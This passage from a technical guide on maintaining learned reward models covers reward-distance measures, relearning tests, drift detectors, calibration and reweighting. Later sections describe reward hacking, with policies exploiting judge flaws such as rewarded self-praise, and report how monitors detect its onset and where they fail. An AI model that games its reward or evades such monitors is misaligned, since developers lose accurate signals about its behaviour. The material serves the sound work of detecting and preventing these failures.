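The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over them. The earlier shaping adds 9 points for entering the vault and subtracts 10 for leaving it. When the courier enters the vault, the first term in the brackets adds 0.9 times the average reward for leaving it, which cancels the 9 points. The second term corrects for the potential of the state the courier leaves, and the third removes what is left of the averages.

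EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a set of transitions and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues measured the distance between the true reward in a maze and two learned rewards. It was 0.07 for a reward learned from preferences and 0.57 for a state-only reward learned with AIRL. They then moved the wall and trained new policies on each reward. The policies trained on the preference-based reward scored −5.0, compared with −22.7 for the AIRL reward and −6.6 for the true reward. The distance had correctly predicted which learned reward would transfer, even though AIRL had done much better in a similar test by Fu and colleagues.

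EPIC pairs states at random instead of using the dynamics, so it also compares the rewards on impossible moves, such as teleporting from the entrance to the vault. This makes sense when the dynamics may change, because an impossible move may become possible. Ignoring the dynamics also allows a guarantee that, under new dynamics, the loss from using the wrong reward is at most a multiple of the EPIC distance. At a discount factor of 0.9, that multiple is at least 160 times the size of the true reward, so the guarantee is useful only when the distance is very small. The guarantee also requires the comparison data to include every transition that the best policies for the two rewards would make.

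A learned reward's scores for impossible moves are close to arbitrary, which can mislead a comparison between rewards. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a simulated robot arm. On transitions from random play, EPIC put a reward learned from preferences slightly closer to the true reward than one fitted directly to numerical scores (distances of 0.165 and 0.182). But policies trained on the preference-based reward scored only 32.8, compared with 82.3 for policies trained on the other reward.

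Wulfe and colleagues' alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to draw the next states, so it mostly compares rewards on transitions that could happen. It ranked those two rewards correctly, at 0.064 and 0.050. They recommend it when the environment's dynamics will stay about the same. It works badly if neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, because it then mostly measures noise.

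STARC, a family of distances from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also removes redistribution over next states. One version standardises a reward as

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)]

Here S′ follows the environment's dynamics, and V(s) is the expected total reward from state s under some fixed policy, such as random moves. STARC divides the result by its overall size before comparing rewards. The STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way in that environment, and it sets upper and lower limits on the worst possible loss. In small random environments, the distance correlated at 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD.

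The STARC distance between two rewards depends heavily on the dynamics used to compute it. In the jump example, the learned reward gives −20 for the ledge and +20 for the pit. Its distance from the true reward is zero under the old dynamics, where the jump succeeds 50 percent of the time. At a 90 percent success rate, the two rewards favour opposite choices, and the distance is at its maximum. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend using the dynamics of the environment where the developer intends to use the reward.

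| Distance | Differences it ignores | Transitions it scores | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Potential shaping and positive scaling | Any state paired with any other | Learned scores for impossible moves are unreliable |
| DARD | Potential shaping and positive scaling | Mostly moves that a model of the environment predicts | No proven limit on the loss |
| STARC | Potential shaping, positive scaling and redistribution | Moves that are possible in the chosen environment | A result for one set of dynamics says little about another |

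All three distances become less reliable with limited data. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that a grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 pairs of start and end squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. EPIC's averages then include many transitions with no recorded reward. Nyanhongo and colleagues propose a distance with extra averaging terms to reduce the resulting error. They also object that STARC needs the values V(s), which take a lot of computation in a large environment. Estimating them by sampling can make the distances far too large. In one of the STARC experiments, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the true distance was zero, and the estimate for exact opposites was 1.71. The estimates still put the rewards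 in the right order, but a fixed cut-off such as 0.5 would have rejected even the shaped copy.

Poor coverage is more dangerous when it makes a bad reward model look accurate. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near a far corner of the maze, where it gives more than the real goal does. Policies trained on Mirage did terribly, yet its EPIC distance from the true reward was almost zero on expert data and 0.02 on random play. The distance rose to 0.40 on data from a policy that mixed expert and random play, because that policy often got round the wall and then strayed.

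The main obstacle is that a studio rarely has a trusted reward to compare against. It could train a reference once on a large, carefully checked set of labels from the new version. If the reference is within an EPIC distance of 0.05 of the true reward, a stored model at 0.10 from the reference is at most 0.15 from the true reward. But the studio can't measure how far the reference is from the true reward, and a good reference could replace the stored model. Training one is easier to justify when there are many stored models to screen. Without a reference, the studio can still compare models trained with different methods or data. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a large group of similar rewards is more likely to be right, although models trained on the same biased labels would also be similar.

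### The relearning test

In a relearning test, the developer freezes the reward model, trains a new policy on it from scratch, and judges that policy by an independent measure. The original policy's success can't replace this test, because that policy learned while the reward model was still changing. In the unaltered maze from Gleave and colleagues, the policy that AIRL trained alongside its state-only reward scored −5.4, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward, but a new policy trained on the finished AIRL reward scored −27.3.

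Many studies of learned rewards never test whether the reward can train a new policy. For example, *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) reports near-expert play in Catcher, a simple game about catching falling blocks. The score came from the policy trained together with the reward, so it doesn't show whether the reward could have trained another one.

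McKinney and colleagues studied such failures in preference models. Their first experiment used Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, collected over 50 rounds. In every round, the original policy trained on the current reward model and produced new clips. A program compared pairs of clips using the true reward, with random mistakes that followed the Bradley-Terry model, and the reward model trained on the resulting labels.

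The researchers varied how long the original policy trained between rounds, up to a total of eight million steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times, then trained five new policies on each frozen reward model, for a total of 50 relearning runs. They judged all the policies by the true reward.

Longer training improved the original policies but worsened the relearned ones. A developer who looked only at the original policies would have chosen the longest training, which produced the reward models least suited to reuse.

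McKinney and colleagues attribute this to the clips used to train each reward model. With one million total steps, the clips ranged widely from bad to good running. With eight million, the original policy soon ran well, so nearly all the comparisons were between good clips. Those comparisons gave the reward model little information about how to get from flailing to running, which a new policy has to learn first. The late discriminators that stopped penalising early mistakes had a similar problem, but this reward model was trained on human-style comparisons. The explanation is plausible but unproven, since the researchers didn't vary the mix of clips separately from the number of steps. In a small grid world, longer training did not make relearning noticeably worse.

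The second experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with two rooms joined by a gap two squares wide. The agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. Because the original policies mostly stayed there, few of the 2,500 comparisons showed the outer room. A single neural network sometimes scored squares in the outer room higher than any square in the inner room. Some relearned policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with scores near zero.

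An ensemble of five networks removed these failures, and every relearned policy did at least as well as its original. Each network trained on a different random resample of the comparisons, and the reward was the average of their rescaled outputs. If one network mistakenly gives an outer square 30 points and the other four give it none, the average is 6, which is less attractive than an inner room worth 10. The ensemble hardly changed the original policies' performance, so only the relearning test revealed its benefit.

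In this grid, the researchers calculated the relearned policy directly from each reward, so the large differences between runs came from the reward models, not from luck in training the new policies. A studio therefore has to test the exact model it plans to reuse, because a good result for another model trained the same way is weak evidence.

The most important limit for reuse is that the environment never changed in these experiments, so the results don't show how often an update causes failure. The labels also came from a program whose mistakes followed the formula that the reward model assumed, and real annotators' mistakes fit it less neatly. The tasks were simple too, and the true reward in Half-Cheetah is almost a weighted sum of the model's inputs.

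### Making the relearning test informative

The studio should train the new courier in the new version of the game, since success in the old one is weak evidence that it can handle the changed rules. The independent measure can be people's judgments of the courier's play, or a simple count such as how often it leaves with the key. Another reward model trained on the same labels wouldn't be independent, because it may share the first one's errors. In a chat product, training "from scratch" would normally mean starting from the language model as it was before any training on this reward model. People would then compare the newly trained model's responses with those of the current product.

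If the new courier plays badly, either the reward or the training may be at fault. To tell which, the studio can train another courier with the same algorithm on a simple hand-written reward, such as points for reaching the exit. If that courier also fails to learn, the studio can't conclude anything about the stored model from the test. The studio needs several training runs either way, because a single run can fail by chance.

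A good result can also be misleading. Suppose people prefer the vault to the cellar and the cellar to a pit, but the reward model ranks the pit above the cellar. The new courier still goes to the vault and passes the test. If a later patch closes the vault, a courier trained on the same reward jumps into the pit. The studio can look for errors like this by repeating the test in a variant where the best route is blocked.

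### Deciding whether to reuse the model

Before collecting any labels, the developer should check that the model's input can represent what has changed, including any new actions.

Next, the developer tests the model on a sample of fresh comparisons, with separate samples for important new content. If accuracy falls on new pairs but not on old ones, and people agree with each other as much as before, the developer shouldn't reuse the model without changes. If accuracy falls on both, people's preferences or the labelling instructions have probably changed. A model that passes may be good enough to choose among a few candidates if the test pairs came from similar candidates.

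Training a new policy on a stored reward model requires stronger evidence, because training will push the policy toward behaviour that the model scores too highly. If a trusted reward exists, the developer can measure each stored model's distance from it and discard the worst models before training any policy. A large distance is a reason to look for the transitions where the two rewards differ, but it doesn't prove that the model will fail. In McKinney and colleagues' small grid world, the EPIC distance grew with longer training, but the relearned policies did as well as before.

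The relearning test in the new version should come last. If the model passes, the developer can reuse it and monitor it in operation. If it fails after passing the comparison test, the most useful evidence is the new policy's behaviour. The developer can select clips that got high scores from the reward model but low scores from the independent measure, and have people compare them with ordinary good play. These comparisons fill gaps in the old labels, so they should go into the next test sample and, if the developer decides to retrain, into the training data. The two sets should use different clips.

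## Detecting drift while the reward model is in use

A reward model that passes its tests can become unreliable later, because the content, the policy and people's preferences keep changing. Rerunning every test each week would be impractical, so developers monitor signals that are easier to measure and investigate when one changes.

### Four things to watch

The policy starts from inputs, such as dungeon levels or conversations, and produces outputs, such as playthroughs or responses, which the reward model scores. Developers can also regularly collect a small sample of new human labels and check how often the reward model agrees with them.

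| What to watch | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | New content, such as mushrooms or prompts in another language | A change in the policy, or in what people want from the same inputs |
| Policy outputs | Policy-induced shift, new actions and often new dynamics | Whether the new behaviour is better or worse |
| Reward scores | A move towards higher, lower or more extreme scores | The reason, since a better policy, easier levels and an exploited error can all raise the average |
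| Agreement with new labels | Falling accuracy, including from changed preferences | The cause of the fall, and failures too rare to appear in the sample |

Monitoring prompts alone is especially risky in chat. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) found in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* that reward models are more sensitive to unfamiliar responses than to unfamiliar prompts. A surge in emojis like the one in Meta's version 12 would appear in the responses even if users kept sending the same prompts.

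### The change that only labels reveal

No label-free detector can find a change in what people want if the inputs and outputs stay the same, because these detectors calculate their statistics from the inputs, the outputs and the scores. If the studio starts to prefer couriers who explore, the existing couriers still play carefully and the stored reward model still gives them high scores. All three distributions stay the same, so the statistics don't change.

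*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) tested four label-free monitors on 1.37 million loans from an 11-year period. The monitors tracked a credit-scoring model's inputs, scores and confidence. Altering the borrowers' data raised the population stability index, a common measure of how far a distribution has moved, by up to 1.84. Companies often treat an index of 0.2 as drift. Altering only the loan outcomes did not change any monitor's readings. This was guaranteed, because none of the monitors used the outcomes, and it means they cannot detect a change that affects only outcomes.

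Label-free detectors are still useful because the two kinds of change often happen together. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) identifies this as an assumption behind these methods. A game update that changes what players want usually changes the content too. Dissatisfied chat users may also complain or ask for another response more often, although a developer who counts complaints is already using them as weak labels.

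Drift detectors can also raise false alarms. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) notes that label-free detectors struggle to distinguish real changes from noise. Even a real change may be harmless. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every drift test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice.

### How the detectors work

A nearest-neighbour detector measures how unfamiliar an item is. An embedding model converts each level or response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar items get similar lists. The developer then calculates the distance from each new item's embedding to the nearest ones in a reference pool. A level full of mushrooms would probably be far from everything in the pool. The detector finds only differences that the embeddings represent, so embedding the prompts alone can't reveal a change in the responses.

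The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two samples of a single number, such as the reward score. For every possible value, it calculates the share of each sample at or below that value, then reports the largest difference between the shares. If 50 percent of the old scores but only 20 percent of the new ones are at or below 6, the difference is at least 0.3. With 200 old scores and 25 new ones, a difference above about 0.29 is significant at the 5 percent level. With 100,000 scores in each sample, that threshold falls to about 0.006, so a trivial difference can trigger an alarm. A developer with that much data should decide in advance how large a difference matters.

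A label-shift test looks for a change in how often each category occurs, even if every item looks familiar. Suppose 80 percent of the courier's playthroughs used to end in the vault and 20 percent in the cellar. In a new window of 50, 30 end in the vault and 20 in the cellar, where the old rates predict 40 and 10. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count:

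(30 − 40)²/40 + (20 − 10)²/10 = 12.5

The 5 percent limit for two categories is 3.84, so the frequencies have probably changed.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations that would be unremarkable one at a time:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the latest observation, measured in standard deviations above its old average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at zero and can't fall below it. With k = 0.5, observations of 1.2, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.0 take the sum to 0.7, 0.9, 1.5 and 2.0. If the average rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the sum grows by about 0.5 each time and reaches an alarm level of 5 after about ten observations. To detect falls, the developer runs a second sum on −z_t.

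If nothing changes and the observations are independent and normally distributed, this alarm still goes off about once every 900 observations. A product that scores a million responses would get about a thousand false alarms a day. Raising the alarm level to 10 reduces false alarms to about one in 140,000 observations, but doubles the delay to about twenty observations. Another option is to feed the detector hourly averages instead of single scores.

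### Tests on streams of decisions

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared these detectors on decision models, not reward models. Decision models are language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to route a customer's message. Each test stream contained 200 familiar items followed by 200 more, some or all of them from a changed source.

To control false alarms, Saeed and colleagues ran each detector on 200 simulated streams without a shift and set its alarm threshold so that 95 percent of them triggered no alarm. On 50 new streams without a shift, the false-alarm rates ranged from 2 to 10 percent, depending on the detector and the model. Ten percent is only five streams, so chance may explain part of the excess over 5 percent. Running several detectors together raises the false-alarm rate. Two independent detectors with rates of 5 percent each would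 produce at least one false alarm in almost 10 percent of streams.

The table gives the share of fully shifted streams that each detector caught with the smaller of the two main models. Brackets show the average delay in items.

| Detector | New subject area | Requests that fit no option | New frequencies of correct answers | Altered list of options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on nearest-neighbour distance | 97% (12) | 98% (7) | 0% | 1% (90) |
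| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on the estimated risk of error | 97% (13) | 100% (16) | 0% | 31% (90) |
| Chi-squared on predicted answers | 97% (10) | 94% (10) | 95% (37) | 70% (96) |

Only the chi-squared test detected changes in frequency, because each item still looked familiar and the model's confidence had not changed. The distance detector missed changes to the options because its embedding covered only the text of the request. Saeed and colleagues therefore recommend running a label-shift test alongside CUSUM on distance.

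A developer would first need to sort responses or playthroughs into categories, because a reward model has no fixed list of answers to count. The streams also changed abruptly, but a product's users may change over months.

An alarm doesn't show that the model has become worse. When the frequencies changed, accuracy stayed at or above its average on the familiar tasks. Distance was also nearly useless for finding individual mistakes. A risk score based on distance alone ranked wrong answers above right ones only 50 to 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Developers should therefore use distance to choose what people label next, not to automatically lower the scores of unfamiliar items.

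### A regular sample of human labels

CUSUM can also track agreement with human labels. Suppose the studio labels 50 random pairs a week, for about $50, and the reward model normally agrees with 72.5 percent of the labels. The weekly agreement rate has a standard deviation of about 6.3 percentage points. A fall to 65 percent is a drop of 1.2 standard deviations, which CUSUM with the same settings detects after about eight weeks on average. With 200 pairs a week, detection takes about three weeks. Eight weeks may be too slow for a game with monthly patches, so the studio should also label a larger sample after each major update.

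The random sample should stay separate from pairs the studio selects because they look suspicious. Pairs with unfamiliar items or unusually high scores are useful for finding errors, but including them in the random sample would lower the measured accuracy even if nothing had changed.

The studio can check for changed preferences by mixing pairs that people labelled earlier into new labelling batches. People also reverse some choices at random, so the studio needs to know how often its annotators do this within a few days. A higher rate of reversals on older pairs, mostly in the same direction, suggests that preferences or the labelling instructions have changed.

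### Uncertainty in the scores

Some signals of drift come from the reward model itself. One is disagreement within an ensemble, which *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) measures as the standard deviation of the models' scores for the same response.

Each reward model's zero point is arbitrary, which can distort this measure. If one model scores two responses to a prompt at 5 and 4 and another scores them at 1 and 0, the models agree completely on how the responses compare, but their scores for each response differ by 4 points. The developer can avoid this by taking each model's score for a fixed reference response to the same prompt and subtracting it from that model's other scores. The models also need similar scales, or the one with the widest range will dominate the disagreement.

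A single model can express uncertainty by giving a range of scores. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained a model that outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. It learns from ordinary preference labels by averaging the Bradley-Terry probability over the possible scores of both responses. The uncertainty of a response is its average overlap with many others:

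overlap = √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

If both standard deviations are 1, two responses have an overlap of 1 when their means are equal and 0.61 when their means are 2 points apart. Sun and colleagues use overlap because a standard deviation of 1 matters a lot if most responses score within a point of one another, and very little if their scores are far apart.

In one comparison, a reward model's uncertainty was clearly higher on five unfamiliar datasets of mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat, while an ensemble of five ordinary reward models was about equally uncertain on everything. The ensemble is therefore not always the safer choice, even though it requires five times as much computation.

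Both methods can miss confident errors. Ensemble members may share a mistake, and the overlap formula gives low uncertainty to any response with an extreme score. If a response's mean is 6 points above the others and all the standard deviations are 1, the overlap is only about 0.01, whether the response is excellent or exploits an error. As Sun and colleagues reversed more of the training labels, uncertainty increased until about half were reversed, then fell as the model became confident in the opposite preference. A model trained on consistent but outdated labels would probably be just as confident.

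### Scores that rise without better behaviour

Reward hacking means earning high scores by exploiting errors in the reward, without doing what people want. A clear sign of it is a reward-model score that keeps rising while an independent measure does not. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a relearning test on Atari games in which the new agent's score from the reward model rose during training while its actual game score collapsed.

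A studio could plot the courier's average reward beside the share of playthroughs in which it leaves with the key. If the reward climbs while the share stays flat, the studio should have people watch the highest-scoring playthroughs. This pattern can be harmless, for example when the courier already leaves with the key every time and is learning to play more carefully.

Developers can also track known weaknesses, such as a preference for long or heavily formatted responses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that policies find new exploits too quickly for this to be enough. The survey describes two broader checks. Evaluator stress tests alter the policy's outputs in controlled ways during training. For example, a developer could reword a response without changing its meaning. A large jump in the score would suggest that the reward model is responding to style. The Cluster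 Separation Index works like a nearest-neighbour detector, looking for responses that are extreme outliers in the reward model's internal representation.

### Calibration while the policy changes

A score that is a probability allows a stricter check, because responses scored 0.8 should be correct 80 percent of the time. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, November 2026) measured whether a reward model stays calibrated as the policy trains on it. The reward model is a language model with about 27 billion parameters that estimates the probability that the final answer to a maths problem is correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from other language models and then froze it.

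A language model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on this reward for 100 steps. At each step it answered 32 problems eight times each, for 25,600 answers in all. Agnihotri and Kapoor checked every answer against an answer key that the judge never used. They grouped the answers by predicted probability, compared each group's average prediction with the share that was correct, and averaged the differences. This calibration error was 0.074, or about 7 percentage points. In a separate run, it was 0.141 with a judge that was built on the same underlying language model and took its probability from that model's next-word predictions.

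The calibrated judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, so there was no sign of growing exploitation. The policy also improved on a separate maths test, from 72.2 to 76.8 percent. Training on the answer key gave 76.9 percent, and training on random rewards gave 72.8 percent.

Calibration was worse on some kinds of problems than on others. In another run on problems that the policy usually failed, the judge's average predicted probability of correctness was 0.28, but only 17 percent of the answers were correct. It still ranked correct answers above incorrect ones 89 percent of the time, so a test of ranking alone would have missed most of the miscalibration. On a separate set of programming answers, only 74 percent of those with a raw score above 0.9 were correct. Developers should therefore measure calibration separately for each subject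 and level of difficulty.

This study is limited as evidence about preference models because it used maths problems, which have fixed right answers. The researchers could therefore grade all 25,600 samples cheaply and almost without error. The same number of human preference labels would cost about $25,600 per run at a dollar each. Those labels would also be noisy, and people's preferences could change during the project. A policy also has more ways to seem good without being good when it writes a long piece of advice than when it solves a maths problem with one final answer.

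Another limitation is that the policy was small, with far fewer parameters than its judge. A stronger or longer-trained policy might find errors that this one could not. Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge that much of the benefit may come from a strong judge teaching a weak model. Each setting was also run only once.

### How early monitors find reward hacking

Researchers can measure how well monitors detect the start of reward hacking only if they know when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) made this possible in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known flaw to an AI judge. The judge scored responses against written criteria, then added 0.5 points if a response had a particular feature, such as praising itself. They dated the onset to the first step at which two smoothed measures both passed a threshold: the difference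 between the flawed and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring responses with the rewarded feature.

Hacking appeared in six of the eight training runs, between steps 68 and 478. It began earlier in runs where the exploited feature was already more common in good responses than in bad ones. Training then reinforces the feature along with the good work, before the policy relies on it. Developers can look for such features in early responses and track them from the start.

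Wang and colleagues gave several detectors the prompts, responses, scores and criteria from the six runs, but not the clean scores. The best was an AI agent that compares early responses with later ones, forms a hypothesis about the exploit and narrows down when it began. On average, its estimates were 20 steps from the reference onset, compared with 33 to 70 steps for general-purpose coding agents. Two fixed monitors that judged each response alone missed the hacking in three of the six runs, even when one of them could also read the score. Monitors of this kind can miss an exploit such as self-praise, which may look normal until it appears in a hundred responses in a row.

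These results show that an agent can tell from a training log when hacking occurred. They don't show how quickly it would raise an alarm during training, because it has to wait for late responses to compare with early ones. They also don't give a false-alarm rate, because all six runs contained hacking. Real exploits may also involve several flaws at once.

Developers can predict when reward hacking is likely to start and watch most closely then. *SimHack* (2026) used 325 training runs on programming problems to build a simulator that predicts the range of likely onset times before training starts. Onset depended on the training settings and chance as well as the model's initial tendency to hack, so that tendency alone was not enough to predict it. Sampling more answers per problem made hacking start sooner, and ordering the problems from easy to hard made hacking worse. Using the simulator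 to change the training delayed onset by 96.6 percent.

A monitor can also become outdated as the policy changes. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) tested frozen monitors that read a language model's internal activity. The researchers passed 553 labelled responses through the model before and after training. After training that used the monitors to shape the reward, the monitors still flagged nearly all the hacking responses, with few false alarms. But the responses were supplied to the model, so the test doesn't show whether the monitors would catch new exploits that the trained model invents.

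### What to log and version

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes maintaining a reward model as a long-term systems problem, because improving the policy can make the reward model miscalibrated or easier to exploit. A developer can investigate either problem only if the records link each score to the software and data that produced it.

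For a random sample of scored items, the log should contain:

- the input, the full output and the time
- the versions of the policy, the reward model and the game or product
- the available actions, including the specifications of any tools
- the raw score, the score after any rescaling, and any measure of uncertainty
- the independent measure of success, if there is one

The raw score matters because many training programs rescale every batch to an average of zero, so a chart of the rescaled average would stay flat even if the raw scores doubled. The sample should cover the whole period, including the earliest outputs, because some exploits are visible only when later outputs are compared with those. Human labels need separate records showing who made each judgement, which version of the instructions applied, and whether the pair was a repeat.

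Developers should version everything that can change a score or an alarm: the reward model's parameters, its prompt or scoring criteria, the rescaling and calibration settings, the embedding model, the reference pool and the alarm levels. A new embedding model changes every nearest-neighbour distance even if the game stays the same. At each release, they can also rescore a few hundred stored items. With the same reward model and settings, the scores should match apart from rounding, so a larger difference points to a software error rather than drift.

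In Solozobov's tests, when the reference period stayed fixed, ordinary changes over the years pushed the combined alarm score to its maximum, so the alarm could no longer distinguish new problems from old drift. If the reference pool instead updates every week, slow drift becomes part of the reference before it can trigger an alarm. The developer should replace the pool only after the reward model has passed a new test on current data, and should keep the old pool to compare later changes with the original version.

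## Choosing between recalibration and retraining

A failed test or an alarm shows that something is wrong with a stored reward model, but not how much work the repair will take. The repair may require anything from one new number to thousands of labels and a newly trained policy. The smaller repairs are worth trying first, as long as the developer knows which errors those repairs can't fix.

### Rescaling the scores

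When a preference model scores one clip 2 points above another, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that people will choose the higher-scoring clip 88 percent of the time. Suppose people who watch clips from the updated dungeon choose it only 73 percent of the time. The model is overconfident, and the developer can correct it with temperature scaling, which divides every gap by the same number T:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid((r(A) − r(B)) / T)

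With T = 2, the gap shrinks to 1 and the predicted probability falls to 73 percent. Gaps vary across real pairs, so the developer chooses the T that best fits a set of fresh labels. A few hundred labels are enough for a rough estimate. If 322 pairs all have a gap of 2 and people agree with the model on 73 percent of them, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, which puts T between about 1.6 and 2.7.

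Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number, so it never changes which clip scores higher. *Safety-Flag* (2026) demonstrates this with language models that moderate content. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but the rates of false alarms and misses stayed the same. Although these were not reward models, the arithmetic is identical, so a reward model that ranks a pit above the key will still do so after rescaling.

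Rescaling matters when another part of the system uses the size of the scores. A studio that sends a comparison to a person whenever confidence is below 80 percent would now send pairs with a gap of 2. Rescaling can also change policy training, because developers often subtract a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from a reference policy. Halving the reward has the same effect as doubling β, so the new policy will stay closer to the reference unless the developer also halves β.

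A single temperature can fit the model's average accuracy but be wrong for each kind of content. Suppose that when the gap is 2, the model is right on 88 percent of familiar pairs but only 58 percent of pairs with mushrooms. If the two kinds are equally common, the average is 73 percent. Setting T = 2 gives the model 73 percent confidence on both, which is too low for the familiar pairs and too high for the mushroom pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the same problem with coding and creative-writing prompts, and warns that a fitted correction becomes outdated as the policy improves. The developer can fit a separate temperature for each kind of content, but each temperature needs its own labels.

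### Reweighting old labels

Changing the rankings requires retraining, but not necessarily new labels. The old labelled pairs came from an old policy, and the developer wants a model that is accurate on what the current policy produces. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama use importance weighting for this. Each old pair's training loss counts in proportion to how much more likely the pair has become:

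w = P_new(pair) / P_old(pair)

The average of w × loss over the old pairs then estimates the average loss over new ones. The probability of a labelled pair is the product of four probabilities: that the prompt s appears, that the policy writes response A, that it writes response B, and that people make the recorded choice. The first and last don't depend on the policy, so they cancel:

w = [π_new(A|s) × π_new(B|s)] / [π_old(A|s) × π_old(B|s)]

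If the old policy wrote A 20 percent of the time and B 10 percent, and the current one writes them 40 and 30 percent of the time, the probability of drawing the pair rises from 0.02 to 0.12, so its label gets a weight of 0.12 / 0.02 = 6. This weight is correct only if the prompts and people's preferences have stayed the same. If people now prefer the other response, the weight makes an outdated label six times as influential.

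Ackermann and colleagues explain over-optimisation as covariate shift under a misspecified reward model, meaning one that can't represent people's preferences exactly. Such a model has to compromise, and it fits best where the training data are densest. If the model could represent the preferences exactly, the weights would hardly matter, because with enough labels it would be right everywhere.

Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can learn only "longer is better" or "shorter is better". Most of the old policy's answers are under 200 words, so the reward model learns that longer is better. Training then pushes the policy to 300 words, where shorter is better. Labeling more of the old policy's answers wouldn't help, but giving more weight to the few old pairs of long answers would. The reweighted model would be wrong about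 short answers. It would suit the current policy but could mislead a new one that starts with short answers, so it needs its own relearning test.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method with a large reward model in place of human judges. The large model labelled about 278,000 pairs, which they used to train a smaller reward model. They then alternated between training a language model and retraining the small reward model with new weights. The table shows how often the large model rated the trained language model's output above a reference answer. The method's results were measured after two corrections.

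| Task and language model | Ordinary training | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

For a model with a billion parameters, the corrections increased the total running time from 549 to 653 minutes. Much of the gain may come from another part of the method, which moves the penalty's reference to the latest policy after each correction. In a separate single-run comparison, moving the reference while keeping the old reward model raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 percent. The full method reached 71.7 percent, so moving the reference alone produced about two-thirds of the improvement.

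The weights in these experiments were also very close to 1. If each token in a pair of 100-token responses becomes 5 percent more likely, the pair's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 17,000 into about 1.01. This makes training more stable but reintroduces some of the bias that the weights are meant to remove.

Without flattening, poor overlap between the old and new policies makes the method unreliable. Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that grows in proportion to the largest weight, so offsetting a tenfold increase in that weight takes roughly a hundred times as many labels. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of labels is (Σw)² / Σw². If 990 of 1,000 pairs have a weight of 0.1 and the other ten have 90.1, the set is worth about 12 equally weighted pairs. If the old courier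 had no lockpick, reweighting cannot produce labels for using one.

The developer also needs to know how likely the old policy was to produce each labelled response. A studio that keeps its old policies can calculate this probability, but it can only estimate it for recordings of human players.

### Updates without new human labels

The current policy can produce any amount of fresh behaviour, but people have to be paid to label it. Two methods from 2026 instead use the reward model's own scores as labels.

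*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called SAVE. At each training step, the policy writes 16 responses to a prompt. An extra output of the reward model, called the anchor, predicts the average score of the policy's responses to that prompt. The update raises the scores of responses above the anchor and lowers those of responses below it. At first it uses only responses at least 1.1 points from the anchor, but this minimum distance shrinks to zero by halfway through training.

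The anchor keeps SAVE from widening meaningless score gaps between correct answers, a mistake that simpler methods make. In one example, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography" were both correct and scored 7.47 and 7.72. A method that treats the highest-scoring response as better than the lowest-scoring one would widen that gap. SAVE put both answers in the upper group because they scored above the anchor of 5.38.

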